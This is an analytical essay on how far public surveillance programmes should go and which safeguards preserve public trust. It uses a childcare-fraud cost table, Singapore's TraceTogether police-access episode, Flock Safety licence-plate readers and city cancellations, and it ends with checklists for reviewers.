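1. Ask whether the system would be acceptable if it worked perfectly. If a perfect version would end lawful protest, stop here.
2. Describe the harm from one missed case. If it is small and repeated, choose the level with the best overall result. Let the worst case decide only if the harm would be vast and irreversible, and even then look for a narrower control first.
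3. List the possible levels from least to most intrusive. Random audits and checks on results usually come near the start.
4. For each step up, estimate how much more harm it would prevent, and subtract whatever would only move elsewhere.
5. Multiply the number of innocent people the step would flag by what would happen to each. If an officer glances at a photograph and deletes it, the driver loses almost nothing. If an agency freezes a benefit, a family may lose its home.
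6. Ask who can leave, and what they would lose. If offenders can leave easily, the step achieves little. If innocent people would leave a service they need, count that as a cost. If nobody can leave, as with public roads, their staying isn't consent, and they need some other way to object.
7. Stop before the first step that does more harm than good, and set a date to measure again.

Suppose an agency pays a childcare subsidy to 100,000 families. It starts with random audits. It could then match every claim against payroll records, and after that read families' bank accounts continuously. Each false accusation does £2,000 of harm. Each eligible family that leaves the programme costs society £3,000, after subtracting the subsidy it no longer receives.

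| Step | Extra fraud prevented | Running cost | Innocent families accused | Eligible families who leave | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | £4m | £1m | 50 (£0.1m) | 100 (£0.3m) | +£2.6m |
| Payroll matching | £5m | £1m | 500 (£1m) | 400 (£1.2m) | +£1.8m |
| Reading bank accounts | £3m | £1m | 600 (£1.2m) | 2,000 (£6m) | −£5.2m |

The agency should stop at payroll matching. The third step would appear to gain £0.8 million if the agency ignored the eligible families who would leave because of it, but it does more harm than good if more than about 270 of them leave. Nobody can forecast that number precisely, but an overseer can reject the step without knowing whether it is 500 or 5,000.

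## Choosing safeguards that keep public trust

The childcare agency was right to stop at payroll matching, but that step still drives away 400 eligible families, at a cost to society of £1.2 million. A safeguard that brought back a quarter of them would be worth £300,000, so the agency could justify it if its cost plus any fraud it let through came to no more than that. But families who don't believe in the safeguard won't come back, however well it works.

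Overseers can choose among five main safeguards: firewalls, short retention with limited sharing, access logs that people can inspect, local consent, and a fair process for anyone the system flags. Which of these keep people cooperating depends on why they cooperate.

### Compliance from power and compliance from trust

In Becker's model, people obey when the expected penalty is high enough. The psychologist Tom Tyler tested a different explanation in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. People's views of the authorities depended less on whether they had won their case than on what Tyler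 calls procedural justice, which here meant whether someone neutral and polite had listened to them.

His evidence is self-reported, and law-abiding people may have more pleasant dealings with the police. In a later experiment, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), David Weisburd and colleagues trained some of the officers who patrolled 120 high-crime places in three American cities. Recorded crime fell by about 14 per cent relative to the places with untrained officers. But residents' ratings of how fair and legitimate the police were didn't measurably change, so an overseer who relied on an opinion survey would have missed the benefit.

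Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends a pyramid of responses to rule-breaking. The regulator starts at the wide base with advice and persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines if the person doesn't respond, and keeps prosecution or loss of a licence for the top. It moves back down when the person cooperates. This spares people who made an honest mistake and reserves the expensive penalties for those who don't respond to milder ones.

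The pyramid needs a credible threat of serious penalties at the top. Ecuador's tax authority sent thousands of polite notices that it lacked the resources to follow up, and most companies ignored them. The pyramid also gives deliberate cheats one free attempt, since they can expect only a letter the first time. An operator can reduce that problem by asking for the money owed in the letter, so that cheats at least lose what they gained.

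Erich Kirchler and his co-authors distinguish enforced tax compliance, which comes from the authority's power to catch and punish, from voluntary compliance, which comes from trust. Two tax offices might each collect 95 per cent of what people owe, one because people fear audits and the other because people think it treats them fairly. If a budget cut halved the number of inspectors, the first office's revenue would fall more than the second's.

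*Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (2019), by Larissa Batrancea and colleagues including Kirchler, tested this distinction on 14,509 people, most of them students. Participants read about an imaginary country whose authorities were trustworthy or untrustworthy, and powerful or weak, and said how much tax they would pay. Trust and power each increased intended compliance. Voluntary compliance was more strongly linked to trust, and enforced compliance to power.

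Power and trust also each added less when the other was already high. To use invented numbers, if intended compliance is 40 per cent with neither, 65 with power alone and 70 with trust alone, it might be 80 with both, not the 95 expected from adding the two effects. If real taxpayers behave this way, an operator whose software makes it very powerful could lose people's trust and see little change in its revenue. The damage would show up first where nobody can compel cooperation, such as in surveys, clinics and witness statements. But the experiment measured intentions about a fictional country, so it is much better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

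### Firewalls, and Singapore's broken promise

A firewall keeps monitoring data from enforcement, which loses any leads the data would have provided. An operator can write the firewall into law or build it into the system, for example by storing names apart from records. The most common weakness is that the promise not to share data rests on policy, which a later official can reverse, as happened with American Medicaid records.

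Singapore's limit on the use of its Covid-19 contact-tracing data failed because an existing law overrode it. In the TraceTogether programme, phones and small tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals when people were near each other. In June 2020, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that the data would be used purely for contact tracing. But Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code let police demand the data for any criminal investigation, and they had already done so in a murder case, according to the newsletter We, The Citizens (2021). The government disclosed this in January 2021 and changed the programme's privacy statement. Fortune (2021) reported that the government made a rare apology but kept the police access and planned a law to define it. The law limited access to seven categories of serious crime.

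The police had a strong argument, because many people would be appalled if detectives weren't allowed to look at a record that might show who was near a murder victim. The government could have put an exception for such cases in the law before launch, when people were still deciding whether to join.

Some users told reporters they would limit their use of the app or token, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021). But very few left the programme. The news site Mothership (2021) reported that 350 people asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure. By the end of April, 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021). *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme (PQ Reply by Minister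 Josephine Teo)* (2022) gives a total of about 5,900 for the 16 months to April 2022, or about one user in 830. That averages about 370 a month, so the number in the first month after the disclosure was not unusual.

Membership grew. Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021) put it at almost 80 per cent of residents in early January, and by the end of April it was about 92 per cent of everyone over the age of six. The broken promise could still have damaged trust without reducing membership, because the government was making the app or token a condition of entering many public places, and leaving the programme meant giving up much of ordinary life. A person who no longer trusted it could stay registered and leave the token at home whenever nobody would check, which the number of deregistrations wouldn't show. The number of contacts recorded per active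 device, before and after the disclosure, would have been a better measure.

According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government closed the programme and had deleted its data by February 2024, except for the data from the murder case. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case the conviction is legally challenged.

### Flock's plate readers: the benefits and the misuse

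American towns joined Flock Safety's license-plate reader network voluntarily, so they could leave when they lost trust in it. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use the network, according to NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The software alerts police when a camera detects a car on a list, such as a stolen one, and officers can search for where a car has been. Much of the network's value comes from police forces sharing records. A gang that steals from shops in three states may look like a local nuisance to each force until they do.

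In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), writes that the technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Read 20 Billion License Plates A Month* attributes to him a similar figure of roughly one million arrests, which are not the same as solved crimes. Neither number measures how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

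NPR mentions a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras can deter car theft. That would be more valuable than helping to find stolen cars, because the owner never loses the car. Before relying on the study, an overseer should check whether thefts rose in nearby towns without cameras, since thieves can move elsewhere more easily than most people can.

*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases in which officers were accused of or charged with unauthorised searches, many of them to track partners, former partners or relatives. NPR reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the network to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Nearly 50 cases is few for a network of this size, but these are only the ones somebody found. We can't estimate the true number without knowing how many searches anyone checked.

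### Short retention and limited sharing

Once an operator has deleted a record, nobody can misuse it. Suppose a woman drives past four cameras a day. If the operator keeps records for 30 days, an officer can look up about 120 of her movements. If it keeps them for seven days, the officer can look up 28. Shorter retention helps protect her from someone reconstructing her past, but much less from a former boyfriend on the police force who wants to know where she was last night. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data within minutes, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson notes in *Clocking Flock*, an article in the security industry magazine Security Management. Under that rule, police can no longer search past movements, but they can still catch a stolen car because the software immediately checks each plate against a list of stolen cars.

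In August 2026, Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. According to Flock Safety, the new default applies only to new law enforcement customers and existing customers keep their current periods, so the agencies whose practices had caused the protests did not have to delete anything sooner. Langley says that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week more than 90 per cent of the time. If that is right, the shorter period should hinder few investigations, though a late search may be for an unusually serious crime. Langley also introduced a way to keep particular records longer as evidence.

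Limits on sharing have often failed without the agency noticing. A report by the City of Berkeley (2026) describes another Californian city where a statewide search feature had been active on 29 of 30 cameras since their installation. More than 250 agencies ran some 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut down the cameras when he found out. In Pflugerville, Texas, 1.6 million searches by outside agencies came to light only after a resident requested public records (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*).

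Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that the weakest policy in a shared network ends up governing everyone's data. Some platforms share data broadly by default, so an agency can make its most important decision just by leaving the settings unchanged. An overseer should therefore check the live settings as well as the contract.

Flock now lets cities choose which types of offence outside agencies may search for, so a city can exclude immigration enforcement. This relies on officers giving the true reason for each search. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reports that Flock's earlier filter for forbidden searches accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as reasons. Flock later replaced the text box where officers typed their reasons with a menu, which showed them which answers were acceptable.

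All this evidence is about what agencies and officers did. It shows that careless sharing exposes people's data, but not whether drivers behave differently where data is kept only briefly.

### Access logs that people can inspect

Estonia's public agencies exchange data through a common system that records each request. Residents can log in to the state portal to see which agencies have looked up their records, at least in the databases connected to its tracking service. If a search seems odd, they can ask the agency to explain it or complain to the data protection inspectorate.

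Every resident can therefore act as an auditor, with knowledge that supervisors lack. An officer's former girlfriend would immediately recognize her own name in a list of searches, but a police sergeant reviewing the same list can't tell that she once dated the officer.

A log could also hamper enforcement by warning a suspect. An operator can delay entries about live investigations, but someone then has to check that officers don't claim that every search is part of one. Logs also fail if they leave out important databases or if hardly anyone reads them. Estonians' heavy use of online public services is only weak evidence that the logs made people trust those services, because people may use them for convenience.

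Flock's logs are mainly for the agencies. More than 1,500 agencies have published a page showing their policies and search activity, but a woman couldn't learn from a summary of her town's searches whether anyone had searched for her car. A plate-reader version of Estonia's system could show registered owners the searches for their own plates after a delay of, say, 90 days. It would need to be designed carefully, because a violent husband may be the registered owner of the car his wife drives.

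Inside an agency, a log deters misuse only if officers expect someone to read it. Atstupenas recommends random audits in which a supervisor compares the reason given for a search with the case file. Suppose a department checks 5 per cent of searches and recognises every false reason. An officer who looks up his former wife once has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. If he does it 40 times, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a stalker than an officer who makes a single search out of curiosity. To catch single searches, the department may need software that flags searches of relatives' plates.

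Flock introduced such software, called Audit Assistance, in spring 2026, and more than a third of its customers had adopted it by August. Rankin and Lauer report that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees that month after the tool exposed misuse, including searches for friends and family. Every law enforcement customer must use Audit Assistance by the end of 2026. Each search will also need a case code except in emergencies, and if a user's activity looks abnormal, the system will lock them out until an administrator reviews it.

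These are real improvements, because the agencies least interested in checking their officers were probably the least likely to volunteer. But an officer can attach a genuine case number to a private search, and the administrator who reviews it may be a friend. In *Flock announces security changes after dozens of reports of law enforcement abuse* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told ABC News that Flock was still asking police departments "to police themselves". He wants officers to get a warrant, which would leave the decision to a judge. That would slow urgent searches unless the law made an exception for them.

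### Local consent, with the power to end the contract

San Diego's council reviews the city's surveillance technologies every year and can withdraw permission for any of them. On 16 November 2026 it voted unanimously to stop using Flock and 5–2 to end the city's "smart streetlights" programme, but renewed dozens of other police tools, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a repost of a local television report. The council had brought the review forward because police had used the plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim, with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The police said the tracking was authorised and part of an internal investigation. Audit software would not have flagged a search that the department considered legitimate, so the objection to the rule itself had to come from an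 outside body.

When a city ends a contract, its police lose whatever help the system provided. *Another Oregon city ending its Flock cameras contract, despite reporting some success* (Higginbottom, 2026) describes how Winston, Oregon, cancelled its eight cameras, which cost $24,000 a year, even though police reported some success with them. Budget cuts were part of the reason, so cancellations are not always about privacy.

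A vote to cancel doesn't always switch the cameras off. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist's car. The journalist, Feder (2026), writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month later the company still wouldn't say when it would remove the equipment, and the police chief unplugged it. Even after a town cancels, cameras in the next town can still record its residents.

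TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, about 165 of them in 2026 and 90 in August alone. The figures come from Secure Justice, a group that opposes the cameras. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew, and dates each by the vote or news report, not by when the cameras stopped. Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but didn't publish the number. Both sides could be right. If Flock has around 5,000 customers, it lost about 3 per cent of them in 2026, so most councils kept their cameras.

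Opposition came from both parties. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, cancelled with Flock on the same day. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways and that the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras.

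Some people didn't wait for a vote before acting against Flock cameras. By August 2026, NPR had found local reports of vandalism against the cameras in at least 36 states. People had sawn them down, painted them and shot at them. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke held up a sign on a roof rake to block a camera's view while he waved to drivers. He also stopped the camera from recording, but he did so openly and left it intact. A vandal overrides neighbours who may have voted for the cameras and leaves taxpayers with a bill. News reports alone can't show whether towns with regular public reviews have less vandalism.

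The cancellations are evidence of how councils and the people who attend their meetings behave. A quiet majority may have wanted to keep the cameras, and so may some victims of crime. The mayor of Columbus, Ohio, said he had heard from such victims, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

### Notice, correction and appeal

A wrongly flagged person needs to learn that the system flagged them, see the evidence, and reach someone who can correct the error. With a plate reader, an error is easiest to correct before the stop, when an officer can compare the photograph with the car ahead. Langley says officers should always do this.

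Sources disagree about how often the alerts are wrong. Langley reports fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. But according to NPR, a Californian police department's 2024 analysis found that Flock had misread the plate in 71 per cent of the alerts it sent. The software may have improved since then. Langley's figure also includes only reported errors, and an officer who sees that the plate is wrong and drives on may never report it.

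An audit in Los Angeles gives another reason to doubt the lower figure. The Record reports that the audit alleged police had investigated 161 car owners in two months after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. At nine errors per million, 161 errors would imply nearly 18 million alerts in one city in two months. Some of those flags may have come from outdated lists of stolen cars rather than misread plates, but the effect on the driver would be the same.

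Few passing cars are on a police list, so even a license plate reader that rarely errs can send more false alerts than correct ones. Oakland's police received so many stolen-car alerts that they turned the alerts off, according to Carscoops. Too many alerts can therefore make an operator lose the benefits of monitoring as well as people's goodwill.

Counting complaints, like counting reported errors, misses the mistakes that nobody reports. If a benefit agency wrongly accuses 100 people and 20 of them appeal successfully, its records show 20 mistakes. The other 80 may have been too frightened, busy or ill to appeal. An agency should check a random sample of its decisions instead. It should also pause the penalty during an appeal if the person could lose their home or income.

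This takes staff and delays some justified penalties, and a cheat can appeal just to gain time. Offering help first can reduce the number of appeals. Karnataka's revised tax notices offered help first, but only after traders had protested. The evidence for fair treatment includes effects on behaviour. In the Queensland trial of a rewritten speeding letter, drivers over 25 reoffended less often. That trial involved a small fine, and the result may not hold for someone who could lose a benefit or face deportation.

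### Whether late safeguards restore cooperation

Flock announced its changes on 13 August 2026. Five days later, the council of Oxford, Ohio, considered keeping its cameras with added safeguards but voted 6–1 to end the contract. A councillor told WYSU that members trusted their own police but worried about the other departments that shared the data (*Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest*, 2026). *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that in September, Albany, California, rejected a contract for fewer cameras from a different supplier, Motorola. Earlier, Santa Cruz had cancelled its contract even after Flock told the city that improper sharing had stopped and that new filters would prevent it from recurring (Fortune, 2026).

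The cancellations continued through the autumn. Belmore (2026) explains in *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* that Alexandria's police chief ended the city's contract in October, and the council then took up rules for any future surveillance technology. San Diego followed in November. Columbus had paused its cameras in September after an officer allegedly misused them, and on 2 December its council president announced that the city wouldn't renew its contract because "the public trust has been broken". The mayor still thinks the technology is valuable, but wants an independent audit and safeguards before the city considers it again.

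These cases don't prove that the changes failed. The trackers list only cities that left, not those that considered leaving and stayed. New stories of misuse kept appearing, and campaigners had planned a national week of protest for the days after the announcement. The most important new rules don't become compulsory until the end of the year. A fairer test would compare cities whose contracts came up for renewal shortly before the changes with similar cities whose contracts come up in 2027.

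Still, safeguards introduced after a scandal may bring back fewer people than earlier ones. Suppose an honest loan application is worth 0.4 to Colin before he considers the risk to his data. He would lose 4 if the data were misused, and he thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of that. His expected loss is 0.6, so he doesn't apply. A safeguard that halves the risk reduces his expected loss to 0.3, and he applies. After a scandal, he puts the chance of misuse at 50 per cent, so his expected loss is 2. The same safeguard reduces it only to 1, so he still doesn't apply, even though the safeguard removes more risk than it did before.

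After a breach, an operator probably has to offer proof as well as promises. It could tell the people affected, delete data it should never have held, and let an independent auditor trace what happened. Atstupenas advises police chiefs to disclose how they discovered each case of misuse, even when they learned of it from a reporter. Ferguson suggests that a department that breaks the rules should lose the technology, which would give every officer a reason to object to a colleague's private searches.

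A safeguard may also work better if it comes from someone other than the operator. Court-imposed limits may be one reason West Germany's second census boycott was weaker than its first. In Karnataka, the government itself made the concessions, which calmed most traders, but nobody has shown that they brought the vendors back to digital payments.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Main cost to enforcement | Common way it fails | What the evidence covers |
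|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Lost leads, sometimes in serious cases | An existing law or a new government overrides it | Behaviour, but fear of other enforcement and compulsory use obscure the effect |
| Short retention and limited sharing | No searches of older or distant records | Old customers keep long periods, and default settings share widely | Conduct of agencies, with little on the public |
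| Inspectable access logs | Staff time, and a risk of warning suspects | Nobody reads them, or officers enter false reasons | Misuse that audits exposed, but no measured effect on public cooperation |
| Local consent | Loss of a tool that may work | Councils lack the facts, or cameras stay up after the vote | Votes, cancellations and protests |
| Notice, correction and appeal | Delay, staff and some abuse by cheats | Wrongly flagged people never hear or never appeal | Some measured behaviour, such as repeat speeding, and many opinion surveys |

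The safeguards depend on one another. A council can't give informed consent without logs, for example, and logs matter less if the operator has already deleted most of the data. A reviewer can use these questions before launch and at every renewal:

1. Which law limits each use of the data, and does any other law override it?
2. Which outside agencies can search the data today, according to the system's live settings?
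3. How old are the records that actually help to solve cases? Keep the rest for no longer than that.
4. How many searches did someone compare with a case file last month, and how many had no good reason?
5. What share of flags is wrong in a random sample?
6. How soon does a flagged person find out, and how long does a correction take?
7. What will show whether people are staying away, and did the operator measure it before launch?
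8. Who can end the contract, and by what date must the equipment and data be gone?

The reviewer should suspend the system if any of these conditions holds:

- The operator has used the data for a purpose it had promised to exclude, and nobody independent has yet established how far this went.
- Nobody can produce a complete list of who has access.
- People are losing their liberty, income or medical care because of errors faster than the operator can correct them.
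- The operator refuses a random audit.

Suspension should become permanent if the operator can't fix the fault by a set date. The reviewer should also end a system that follows all its rules if, after a fair trial, its benefits don't exceed its harms, including harm to eligible people who stay away. A suspended system should restart only after a new public vote, because if it restarted automatically, the operator could wait out the suspension without fixing the fault.
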